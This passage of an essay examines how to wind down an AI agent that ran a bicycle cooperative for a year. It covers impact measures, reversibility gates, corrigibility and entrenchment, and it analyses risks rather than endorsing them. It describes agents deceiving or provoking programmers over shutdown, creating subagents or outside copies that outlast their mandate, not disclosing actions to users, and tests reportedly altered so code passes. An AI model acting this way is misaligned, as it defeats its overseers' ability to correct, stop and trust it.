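| Future tasks, exact, no default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned, no default | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with default | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

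The agent with the bonus for returning to the start did exactly as badly as the agent with no bonus wherever the task needed an irreversible step. It avoided the vase because it could reach the goal there without breaking anything. The bonus did not cause its zero in Sushi, because the start was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the bonus was always 0.

The exact future-task agent with a default world made no mistakes on the four grids where it could run. The fifth grid, with three boxes and three coins, needed more memory than the computer had. The learned version could run there but still caused about one side effect per episode. Krakovna and colleagues designed these grids to expose particular faults, so the results show that the simple test has a fault that the newer method can avoid. They are little guide to how well either would work in a business with 40 shops.

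### Undoing what a language-model agent has done

Nobody seems to have applied the future-task method to a language-model agent in ordinary work. Such an agent has no list of all the states a repair shop could be in, or of the number of steps between them. Researchers have mostly gone back to judging one action at a time, asking before a tool call whether anybody could undo it.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this for customer-service agents. A human expert first writes down which tools can undo which others. A call that another call fully reverses can score up to 1. A call with only a partial remedy, for example because of a cancellation fee, scores lower, and one that is irreversible or has an effect outside the system scores 0. A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring call, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. So even when the expert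 is fully confident in a remedy, the call passes only if the expert rates the loss at 0.2 or less.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models in three domains, and average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six agents improved on airline tasks, by between 0.11 and 0.18. The stronger agents often got worse, and the agent with the best airline score without the gate fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with it. Kang and colleagues point out that reward is not a direct measure of prevented harm, so the gate may have prevented some harm that the scores don't reflect. But customers sometimes want irreversible actions, and a gate that tests only for reversibility will block them. The weakest-step rule also brings back the omelette problem, because one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0, regardless of how harmful the other steps are.

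In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) train small models to ask for confirmation before any call that nobody can undo, instead of guarding them. They judge calls by their consequences, so sending an email counts as irreversible even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients have read it. The training worked well for tools the models had practised with but carried over only partly to new ones, apparently because the models had tied the habit to the tools' names.

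Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran the most relevant tests for a wind-down in *Can You Undo It?*, because they undid an agent's changes and checked what else was affected. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly, but erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful procedure merged the versions, which removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look just as it had before the agent arrived, but also deleted a row that somebody had added later.

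These were a few deliberately chosen cases on a local machine, with no two people writing at once. The problem is probably worse after a year, when there are many more rows. Returning to the starting state would have counted as a complete success under the simple test, even though it can destroy work unrelated to the agent.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. For exact restoration, they require that someone has a full record of the earlier state, that whoever restores it already has the authority to do so without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The authority condition is easy to overlook when an agent is wound down. If a technician revokes the agent's credentials, a file the agent could have restored the day before may become hard to recover, even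 though nobody has touched it.

The classes are also less objective than they sound. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75, and most of the rest were more severe. Some of the disagreement was about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might notice the change.

### An agent that gains instead of breaking things

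All of these methods measure losses, but an agent can gain power without losing any option it had before. The copy of the cooperative's agent on an outside server breaks nothing. If anything, the agent can now reach more states than it could by default, and relative reachability does not penalize that.

Attainable utility preservation does. As Naiff and Goel set it out, a designer picks a list of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty for the action is

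Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ |Q_i(s, ∅)|

Taking the absolute value of the difference makes a gain count as much as a loss. Suppose an agent could score 0.5 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. It then obtains a company credit card, which raises one score to 0.9 and leaves the other unchanged. A measure that counts only losses gives 0, while attainable utility preservation gives 0.4/1 = 0.4. Money, copies and permissions help with most goals, so even a fairly arbitrary list of auxiliary goals should discourage an agent from collecting them.

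This is closer to what a wind-down duty requires, because an agent that gathers less power has less to give up at the end. But it also discourages welcome gains. Lindner and colleagues imagine the AI in their chemical plant discovering a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while it does its other work. An impact penalty would encourage the AI not to capture it. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but Lindner and colleagues regard that choice as an open problem.

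Naiff and Goel also describe a way around the penalty. The formula covers only what the agent itself could do, so if the agent creates a second agent that it does not control, and the second one gathers power, the first agent's own abilities may hardly change. This does not work against a penalty on lost abilities, because a second agent that gets in the way still reduces what the first can do. An agent might also persuade a person to act on its behalf. The outside copy could count as a second agent if it runs independently, so the method might miss one of the effects it seemed best suited to catch.

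### Whose options should count?

The formulas also have difficulty with an agent that is about to retire, because they measure what the agent can still do, and a retired agent can do nothing. Measuring the day before retirement does not help much, because a capable agent can reverse effects that nobody else can. Naiff and Goel make the general point that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and still keep its ability to achieve its goals. The cooperative's agent still controls prices because it can retrain the pricing model at any time, but the cooperative has lost control of them because nobody else can retrain the model.

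It therefore seems better to count the options the principal will have after the agent has gone. The cooperative will have to live with the effects, and it does not know what it will want in two years. It may want to sell some of the shops or stop taking online bookings. An agent can avoid making such changes harder, even though it cannot prepare for each of them.

AI safety theory has a concept for this, called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive, for a given set of goals, if switching it on leaves people at least as able to pursue each of those goals as they would have been with it off:

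V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

V_P is what people would achieve if they wanted P and acted accordingly. The AI does not have to know which of the goals people actually have. One could make this comparison at the end of a mandate by asking whether the cooperative, with the agent gone, can pursue its plausible aims at least as well as if it had never engaged an agent. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a rule for retirement, so it is an extension of the theory.

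V_P depends on what the people concerned can actually do. If changing the booking software takes skills that nobody at the cooperative has or can afford to hire, the cooperative can't change it in practice. An agent could pass a test of what is possible in theory and still leave its principal with software it can't change.

The condition forbids nearly everything if the set of goals is large enough, because any irreversible change defeats at least one conceivable goal, such as the goal that the change never happen. Somebody therefore has to choose which goals matter, and impact measures were supposed to avoid that kind of value judgement. This problem seems less serious for a cooperative than for a formula meant to cover the whole world, because the cooperative's members could probably list their main plausible aims in an afternoon and add some tolerance for small losses.

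Commitments are a harder case. A firm often gets a better price by giving up its freedom to leave a contract, and a simple count of options would include the lost freedom but not the discount. Comparing what people can achieve works better, since money saved on a contract helps with most other aims, but it still requires estimating how likely the cooperative is to want to leave. The count also covers only the principal's options, and an agent could widen the cooperative's options by restricting those of its customers.

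### A cure and a contract

A cure for a disease is about as irreversible as an effect can be, because patients who have recovered stay recovered. Nobody should want to reverse it, since almost any aim a patient has is easier to pursue in good health. If doctors can make and prescribe the cure without the agent, the agent also has no position to give up when it is wound down. Doctors can still switch to a better treatment if one turns up.

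Contracts, by contrast, are ended all the time. But if the cooperative cannot afford to end its contract, the agent's choice of supplier will bind the shops long after the agent is gone. This is entrenchment, even if the agent gains nothing from it. Entrenchment therefore differs from irreversibility, because it depends on whether an effect is harder to change than the task required. A cure is supposed to be hard to reverse, but few tasks require a contract that nobody can leave.

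The reversibility test is more useful for working out when someone has to decide about an effect. If the effect is irreversible, they have to decide before the agent acts, when a gate or a request for confirmation can still help. By the wind-down, they can only repair or compensate. Effects that are hard to reverse need attention at the wind-down, particularly if they are getting harder to reverse, while those that are easy to reverse can wait.

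Reversible effects can wait only if somebody knows about them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which 13 earlier language-model agents could take reversible actions. The agents took these more readily than irreversible ones and disclosed little. In one test condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An agent that treats reversibility as permission to act without telling its principal leaves behind many effects that could be reversed but that nobody will think to reverse. The handover should therefore list these changes and explain how to undo each one.

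How hard an effect is to reverse can also change while the agent works. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns a task a reversibility ratio that depends on the tools the agent has, and treats the ratio as known before the agent begins. This is sensible for planning a task, but at the end of a year-long mandate somebody would have to assess reversibility again, because people build on what the agent has done. For example, deleting a new database table on the first day loses no data, but deleting it at the end of the year may destroy a year of records.

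### The supplier contract

The fourth effect on the cooperative's list is the three-year contract with a supplier. Suppose it costs €2,000 a month and has 30 months left when the agent retires. Another supplier now offers the same thing for €1,700. Switching would save €300 a month, or €9,000 over the 30 months, before the cost of getting out. Everything then depends on the exit terms:

| Exit terms | Cost of leaving | Result of switching now |
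|---|---|---|
| Three months' notice, no fee | €900 in delayed savings | €8,100 better off |
| Immediate exit for half the remaining payments | €30,000 | €21,000 worse off |
| No right to leave early | €60,000 for something nobody uses | €51,000 worse off |

The cooperative can easily leave a contract that requires three months' notice, so it can take its time deciding. If it has to pay the exit fee, switching would save money only if the other supplier charged less than €1,000 a month, half the present price. Waiting would not help, because the fee and the possible savings shrink at the same rate. So for most purposes, an agent that signs the contract with the exit fee has chosen the cooperative's supplier until the contract runs out.

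The classes for tool calls do not quite capture this difference. Waghmare and Sufi call an effect compensable if a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded and knowable cost. Both €900 and €30,000 are bounded and knowable, so the contract could be compensable under either set of terms. *Revisable by Design* treats an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. That would separate the two, but somebody has to decide what counts as prohibitive, since €30,000 might be only an annoyance to the 40 shops together but might put a single shop out of business.

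Entrenchment should be judged against what the task required. The agent had a twelve-month mandate but signed a three-year contract. It may have had a good reason, because if the supplier would have charged €2,300 a month for a one-year term, the longer contract saves €10,800 over three years. This looks like a fair bargain if the cooperative can leave on three months' notice. With the exit fee it is doubtful, because the agent has restricted the cooperative's choice of supplier for two extra years in return for a modest discount.

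A better contract would have continued by default, with a right to leave a few months after the mandate ended. The cooperative would then have had time to review the agent's choice before being bound by it any longer. Signing only until the end of the mandate would also have been less than ideal, because the contract would have run out on the day the agent left, when the cooperative had plenty of other things to deal with.

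On the day of the wind-down, the contract should normally stay in force whatever its terms. If the agent's commitments had to be cancelled automatically, the cooperative could pay €30,000 to end a contract it may be happy with. The agent should hand over the exit terms, the notice dates, the cost of leaving now and in six months, and its reasons for agreeing to three years. If the exit terms are lenient, the cooperative can set a review date. If they are harsh and the task did not need them, the cooperative should treat the contract as entrenchment and try to renegotiate, even if it has no current complaint about the supplier.

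The agent signed within its spending limit, but a limit on monthly payments would not have restricted the exit fee, which was €36,000 on the day of signing, with 36 months to run. A principal that wants to keep its options open should also limit the cost of leaving.

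## Can others run, change or drop the result once the agent is gone?

The supplier contract binds the cooperative, but the supplier delivers whether or not the agent is running. Other effects on the list depend on the agent and can keep it in its position after its mandate has ended. Something may still act for the agent, such as a copy, a subagent or a scheduled job. The agent may have built something that only it can operate, such as the pricing model, which nobody else knows how to retrain. Or a rule, such as a by-law, may give the agent a say. The principal has to look for all three, because fixing one does not fix the others. For example, if the principal deletes every copy, the by-law still stands and still nobody can retrain the pricing model.

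### What keeps running

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, distinguishes shutting an AI down from aborting its plan, using the example of an AI that paints a car pink with self-replicating machines. If someone presses a shutdown button, the AI switches off or suspends itself to disk and takes no further action, but the machines it has already built may keep copying themselves. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that a single instruction, at any time, makes all of them and their copies quietly destroy themselves. A plan is abortable if someone can readily switch it to having a very low net impact. The AI has to prepare for this from the start, because the half-finished plan and the abort must have a low impact when combined.

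A full abort would undo too much for a wind-down, since the owner of the car wants the machines to stop but presumably wants to keep the paint. The AI also has to be running to carry out the abort, even if it has little left to do. If the principal has already stopped the agent in an emergency, somebody else must be able to send the instruction.

Like the agents in Zittrain's proposal, helpers could instead stop by default unless the principal renewed their permission, for example every week. This would stop even forgotten helpers, as long as the agent could not renew the permission itself. But the customers' reminder emails would also stop whenever the technician went on holiday, unless the cooperative had already taken over that job.

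*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. A corrigible system does not deceive its programmers, and it repairs a broken shutdown button or at least reports it. It also preserves their ability to shut it down when it creates other agents, so it may create only agents that are corrigible too.

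They then look for a formula that would make an agent behave this way. Their agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. It receives its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the ordinary score is 10 and the programmers will press the button with a probability of one half. The agent can give up 1 point of its ordinary score to deceive them, which lowers that probability to 10%, or to provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected scores are then:

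| Score for shutting down | Leaves the programmers alone | Deceives them | Provokes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by preventing shutdown if it scores less for shutting down than for continuing, and by causing shutdown, perhaps by doing something alarming, if it scores more. In this example, making the two scores equal removes both incentives.

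In this simple version, the shutdown score depends only on the agent's own last action, so an agent that builds a helper in its first step still gets the full score for switching itself off, even if the helper ignores the button. Soares and colleagues therefore add a separate condition that the agent should have an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. They knew of no formula that met all five of their conditions. They also doubted that a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons would work, because the agent would have a reason to search for something the penalty did not cover. For example, a script that reinstalls the agent every Monday is not an agent by most definitions.

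Even without a formula, the condition is a sensible rule for whoever sets up an agent. The principal should hold a control that stops anything the agent starts. Soares and colleagues also assume that the programmers can already specify a safe shutdown, though they admit this is unrealistic and call it a difficult problem in its own right. When an agent has run a service for a year, the wind-down is much of that problem.

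### The copy on the outside server

The seventh effect on the cooperative's list is a copy of the agent on an outside server. The agent may have made it for a good reason, such as keeping bookings open if the main server failed. In that case the cooperative should keep a backup of the software and the booking data, without the agent, in an account under its own name. An archived copy of the agent that cannot start by itself is less worrying, and the cooperative might want one to investigate an old mistake. A copy that can act without anyone at the cooperative starting it should not remain after the mandate ends.

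The technician may have trouble finding the copy. She can ask the agent for a list of everything it has started, but she should compare the list with records the agent did not write, such as hosting invoices, the keys currently in use and the log of connections to the booking database. The copy may have its own credentials, so she should revoke those as well as delete it. For about a month afterwards, she should also watch the database for unexplained requests.

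### Managers who are expensive to replace

If every copy were removed, the fifth effect, the pricing model, would remain unchanged and keep setting prices. But nobody could retrain it, so the prices would gradually go out of date.

Shleifer and Vishny (1989) describe this kind of dependence in human managers. In *Management Entrenchment*, they argue that managers make "manager-specific investments", which are worth more under them than under the best alternative manager, even when these are not the best use of the firm's money. Their argument applies to anyone who values a job. A secretary may design a filing system that others could work out only with great difficulty, and a plant manager may always be in the middle of a project that only he can complete.

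In their model, a manager invests an amount I. Before the firm pays him, it is worth

V_inc = α_inc B(I) − pI

Here α_inc is the manager's ability at running this kind of investment, B(I) is what the investment earns per unit of ability, and p is its cost per unit. Each further unit of investment earns less than the one before. If the board replaces him, the firm is worth

V_alt = α_alt B(I) − pI

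where α_alt is the lower ability of the replacement. The replacement would like to have invested less, but cannot get the money back. (The full model also lets the replacement invest more, which he never wants to do.)

The manager negotiates his pay after he has made the investment, and his pay rises with the gap between V_inc and V_alt. The cost pI is the same in both, so the gap is (α_inc − α_alt)B(I). The gap keeps growing with I even after further investment starts to lose the firm money. In the basic model, only the loss on his own shares in the firm discourages him from overinvesting.

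Suppose the two abilities are 10 and 6, p is 1 and B(I) is 2√I. The manager's pay is a quarter of the gap, and he owns a fifth of the firm.

| | Best for the firm | Best for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 | 196 |
| Value under the manager, before pay | 100 | 84 |
| Value under a replacement, before pay | 20 | −28 |
| Gap | 80 | 112 |
| Manager's pay | 20 | 28 |
| Pay plus his share of what is left | 36 | 39.2 |

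The manager almost doubles the investment. This costs the firm 16 before pay, but he ends up better off, and the firm would now lose 112 instead of 80 by replacing him.

An investment has to be hard to reverse to entrench a manager. Shleifer and Vishny say that hiring workers does little to entrench him, because a successor can fire them, while a specialised plant that can be sold only at a heavy loss entrenches him much more. They also expect managers to prefer unwritten agreements, since a firm keeps the benefit of a written contract when the manager leaves but may lose an understanding that rests on his reputation. Their example is Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. A firm could suffer a similar loss when an agent is wound down if a supplier had agreed in a message to deliver early and nobody had put this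 in the contract.

An agent draws no salary, so it lacks the motive in the model. Philosophers disagree about whether agents will tend to seek power for other reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents do not pursue everything useful to them. He gives the example that he would not rob a bank, even though the money would help him with many of his goals.

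The people winding down an agent don't need to settle whether it wanted to keep its job. Suppose the cooperative told its agent to earn as much as possible in twelve months. The agent would choose the pricing model that worked best while the agent was running it, and would ignore how the model performed afterwards because nobody had asked it to consider that. The cooperative could end up with the same pricing model as if the agent had wanted to keep its job.

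### The replacement test

The gap in Shleifer and Vishny's model suggests a test that does not depend on motive: compare what the result is worth with the agent and what it is worth with the best available replacement. The difference is the cost of removing the agent. With invented figures for the pricing model and a simpler alternative, the comparison looks like this:

| | Yearly earnings with the agent | Yearly earnings without it | Yearly cost of removing the agent |
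|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's pricing model | €100,000 | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| A simpler pricing model | €80,000 | €75,000 | €5,000 |

The agent's more complicated model earns the cooperative €20,000 more than the simpler one during the year of the mandate but €45,000 a year less afterwards, so the gain is gone a little over five months after the agent leaves. If the cooperative had judged the agent on first-year earnings, the more complicated model would have looked like the right choice. A principal who would prefer the simpler model should tell the agent at the start to also count what the model will earn once a successor runs it.

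The best replacement doesn't have to run the same model. Suppose a contractor could build the simpler model at the handover for €10,000. The cooperative would then drop the agent's model, and the cost of removing the agent would fall to €35,000 in the first year and €25,000 a year after that. Even a late handover can therefore help if it includes the sales and price records needed to build a different model.

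Real figures would be much harder to get. As a rehearsal, the cooperative could suspend the agent's access to pricing for two weeks in the tenth month and let the technician or another system take over. If something failed, the agent would still be there to explain it. But two weeks in the autumn would show little about the spring, when a bicycle shop probably most needs its prices to be right.

If the replacement is a new instance of the same AI model, the test would show almost no loss even if nothing else could retrain the pricing model. The cooperative would then still depend on one provider, so it should run the comparison with a person or with an agent from a different provider.

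### Doesn't all skilled work create dependence?

Anyone who is good at a job leaves a gap, so a test that counted every gap against an agent would favour mediocre agents. Shleifer and Vishny concede that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably the best ones for the firm. Keeping the person may even be the right response to dependence. *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* argues that a manager's legacy makes replacement expensive, partly because it still affects the firm's results after the manager leaves, which makes it harder to give a new manager good incentives. A firm may do better to keep the old manager and grant new stock options, even after poor performance.

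This is a good objection to using the €70,000 by itself. Only dependence that the task did not need and that a handover could have removed should count against the agent. With the simpler model, the cooperative could have had automated pricing with a gap of only €5,000. That gap might exist just because the agent is slightly better at the work than its successor, which nobody needs to undo. The other €65,000 comes from choosing a model that only the agent can retrain.

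Avoiding that dependence would have cost €20,000 in the first year, so the agent had some reason for its choice. If the complicated model had earned €300,000, the cooperative might sensibly have accepted the dependence. It could also have asked for a retraining procedure that other people could follow, which might have kept most of the earnings. But the cooperative needed to know about the trade-off before the agent built the model, while it could still choose.

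### Bun's move to Rust

Bun, a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, is a real example of a popular product that an AI system largely wrote. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to move it from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

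The port ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, and Sumner published his account of it in July. The old code had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. As the one engineer on the port, Sumner supervised up to about 64 instances of Claude at a time for 11 days, which cost around $165,000 at API prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Several of Sumner's choices should make the code less dependent on Claude. He asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old architecture, rather than a redesign in the usual Rust style, so that people who knew the Zig version could recognise the new one. One Claude instance wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. Sumner also told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify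 it. The tests contained over a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they did not depend on the language of the code they checked. Anyone who changes Bun later can use them, with or without Claude.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks such a port needs an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well. Bun had both before Claude started. The cooperative has neither, so its booking software would be harder to port, even though it is presumably far smaller than Bun.

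Passing the tests is evidence that software works, but it is weaker evidence that people can maintain it. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old to him and his team, but even if it is, that may not be very reassuring. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, says poor code quality was Bun's main problem before the port, and a faithful translation would presumably have preserved much of it. Kelley is hardly neutral either, since Bun had just abandoned his language. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that, according to critics, some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports no skipped or deleted tests, but that does not rule out changed ones.

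When he wrote in July, about 4% of the Rust code was in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler relaxes some checks. He listed 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and then broke, and said the team had fixed them all.

Outsiders could soon see the Rust version of Bun in use. Sumner said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had included it since a release on 17 June. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own installation. Prisma, which hosts customers' applications, had trouble with memory leaks in the old version and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version against the same failures, found that the new version handled them, and launched a public beta on it.

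A stable release took longer. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reported on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a tagged release. The number of open code changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. This may only mean that Claude can propose changes faster than people can review them, not that people cannot maintain the code. Even so, it is unclear whether a team in that position is in control of its own software.

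Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August (Willison, 2026). The announcement claimed fixes for more than 2,900 issues, but it covered much more than the port, so not all of those fixes can be attributed to the port. Version 1.4.2 later fixed two further regressions, including one introduced in 1.4.1 that had stopped some programs from loading.

Other people can run the result, and the project can still change it. It is less clear whether the team could change it comfortably without Claude. Bun's automatic testing system sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for humans to review. But OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* reported in May that Bun was hiring engineers with more than five years' experience in C/C++ and Rust to maintain the code, as a project should if it does not want to rely on an agent.

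Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether engineers can maintain the code without AI help. One test would be to have them fix a sample of bugs unaided and compare their times with those for similar fixes in the Zig version. Bun's developers may never need the answer, because Bun's owner also makes Claude, but a principal needs it before winding down an agent.

### A rule that gives the agent a say

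The eighth effect is the by-law that requires the agent's approval for changes to the booking software. The replacement test could miss this completely, because the software may earn as much the day after the agent leaves as the day before, and the by-law causes no problem until somebody wants to change something. The cooperative therefore also has to ask who must agree before it can change or drop a result.

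Shleifer and Vishny mention several comparable devices. Some firms have issued debt that falls due if the management changes, which makes dismissing a manager expensive even if the successor is just as good. An agent could produce the same effect by agreeing to a supplier's discount that ends if the cooperative replaces the agent. Shleifer and Vishny treat takeover defences such as poison pills as part of the manager's pay and leave them out of their model, because boards understand and endorse these defences, and because they are neither as specific nor as hard to reverse as an investment in a specialised plant.

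The by-law resembles these defences, since the members could read it before they adopted it. Their approval may make it more legitimate, but the by-law is likely to work badly after the agent has gone. If the agent no longer exists, nobody can give the approval it requires, and the members cannot properly change their own software until they repeal the by-law. If the outside copy is still running, it might answer the request, and a retired agent would then be deciding what the cooperative may do. A successor might also claim the power by arguing that it is now "the agent", although the members never chose to give it a veto.

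Software settings can have the same effect as a by-law and are probably more common. Many code repositories can require approval from a named account before anyone merges a change. If that account belongs to the agent and the technician revokes it, she may no longer be able to update the software. Before the last day, she should look for such settings and for contracts that name the agent as the only contact who may agree to changes.

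The agent may have suggested the by-law for a sensible reason, such as preventing one shop from breaking the booking page for the other 39. The cooperative can keep that protection by requiring approval from its technician or from two shops, and a set of tests that every change must pass. The agent's own veto should end with its mandate at the latest, and it would be better to write that into the by-law when the members adopt it. If they discover the problem only after the agent has gone, they should repeal the by-law by whatever procedure their rules allow, and should not restart the outside copy to ask for its approval.

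## What can the principal's consent settle?

It seems to matter that the members of the cooperative voted for the by-law, while nobody voted for the copy on the outside server. Even after we apply the tests of purpose, reversibility and independence, somebody still has to judge whether an effect is worth having, and the principal is the obvious person to do it. If the cooperative knows about an effect and wants to keep it, nobody needs a general theory of good effects. The tests of purpose could not show whether the cooperative welcomed the receptionist's layoff, but we could ask its board.

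As an alternative to impact penalties, Lindner and colleagues mention asking a human what an AI may change. A person, unlike a penalty, can judge whether a change is good. But people sometimes agree without reading the question, or because it is too late to refuse, and then their approval is poor evidence of what they want.

### Before, during and after the work

The cooperative can consent when it writes the mandate, when the agent asks during the year, or when it reviews the results at the end. Refusing is easiest at the start, because nothing has been built or signed, but the cooperative also knows least then. Permission to sign supplier contracts up to a monthly limit covers contracts that nobody has imagined, including a three-year one with an exit fee. By the twelfth month the cooperative can see what the agent did, but customers and staff have had months to build on it. The cooperative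 tends to know more as refusing gets harder, so no single moment is best for every decision.

Asking for consent during the work is a compromise. The agent can describe a particular action, and the board can still stop it. But each question interrupts somebody, and a technician who gets forty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

The law on human agents requires some kinds of consent to be more specific than others. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal may authorise everything an agent does on the principal's behalf without approving each transaction. But consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent buying from itself, must identify at least the type of transaction. DeMott was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law that courts often follow.

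A mandate for an AI agent could use the same pattern. General permission would be enough for ordinary purchases and page layouts. The agent would have to ask separately about anything that outlasts the mandate, is hard to undo or gives the agent itself a continuing role.

Approval at the end resembles ratification, in which a principal agrees to be bound by something the agent did without authority. If the ratification is valid, courts treat the act as if the agent had been authorized from the start. The supplier contract needs no ratification because the agent stayed within its spending limit, so the cooperative only has to decide whether to keep it. If nobody allowed the agent to make the outside copy, that act does need ratification.

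The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between one person and another, so the definition does not fit software directly. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would not apply agency law directly either. They use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to computer science for the means. Agency law is useful here in the same way, because courts have seen many worthless approvals and their rules describe fairly well how approval goes wrong.

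### Choosing what to ask

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* gives a method for choosing what an agent should ask when it may ask only a few questions. The method divides the features of the agent's surroundings into free features, which the agent knows it may change; locked features, which it knows it may not change; and unknown features. The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

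Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant only if some set of answers from the user would lead the agent to change it. In their example, a robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and the faster ones also require the robot to move one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. A third box and another door are out of the way. The robot does not ask about them, because its best plan would leave them unchanged whatever the user said.

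That leaves four relevant features, and the robot may still have too few questions for them. For this case the agent calculates the maximum regret of each possible query:

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q is the set of features the agent asks about, q′ is another set of the same size, and c is the set of changes the user would allow. The term u(q, c) is the value of the best plan the agent can safely follow once it has the answers. MR(q) is therefore the most value the agent could lose by asking about q instead of a better query. The agent picks the query with the smallest MR(q).

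Suppose the cooperative's agent has found three ways to improve on its current plan. It can carry out only one, and it may ask the board about two things.

| What the plan would change | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Parts supplier | €10,000 |
| Repair prices | €8,000 |
| Parts supplier and central storeroom | €15,000 |

The obvious query asks for everything the most profitable plan needs, but it is not the best one:

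| The agent asks about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and storeroom | The board would allow only new prices | €8,000 |
| Supplier and prices | The board would allow a new supplier and no storeroom, but not new prices | €5,000 |
| Storeroom and prices | The same | €15,000 |

If the agent asks about both the supplier and the prices, it can still gain €10,000 when the board allows a new supplier, and can fall back on the prices when the board does not.

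Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials of the method in a simulated office of 36 squares with ten randomly placed carpets. The method found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over a greedy method, which builds the query up from the most valuable plans, was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

They also consider features that the agent may change only if it changes them back, such as a door that it may open but has to close again. The greedy method used both its questions on the same door, in case the agent could leave it open. It was better to ask about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. An agent with a wind-down duty could ask fewer questions in the same way, by assuming that it has to remove whatever is easy to remove and asking only about the rest.

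*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with an agent that does not yet know any acceptable plan. The agent asks one question at a time until it finds such a plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. Suppose the cooperative's agent is trying to reduce missed appointments with either a deposit or a no-show fee. Both plans require the shops to store customers' card details. With the probabilities from the paper's example, the board has a 50% chance of allowing card storage, a 60% chance of allowing the deposit and a 60% chance of allowing the fee.

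The agent needs 2.24 questions on average if it always begins with the permission it is most likely to get, but only 1.7 if it begins with the stored cards, because half the time the board refuses and the agent can stop after one question. Asking first about whatever every plan needs also seems more honest, since the board hears about the main objection before it has approved the details.

Both methods assume that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings, divided into features that the user also understands. No agent that runs a business for a year has such a model. More basically, regret measures how much a permission would help the task. It leaves out the harm from a mistaken yes, because the user's answers are assumed to be correct. So the question that matters most to the agent's plan may not be the one the principal most needs to think about.

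### The largest effects first

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a fallback in which the agent asks its operators about large effects, which suggests another way to choose. A reliable impact measure would sort the effects by size, so that the operators know about every effect that people would think large. This seems well suited to a wind-down, where the cooperative may have one afternoon to review a year of changes.

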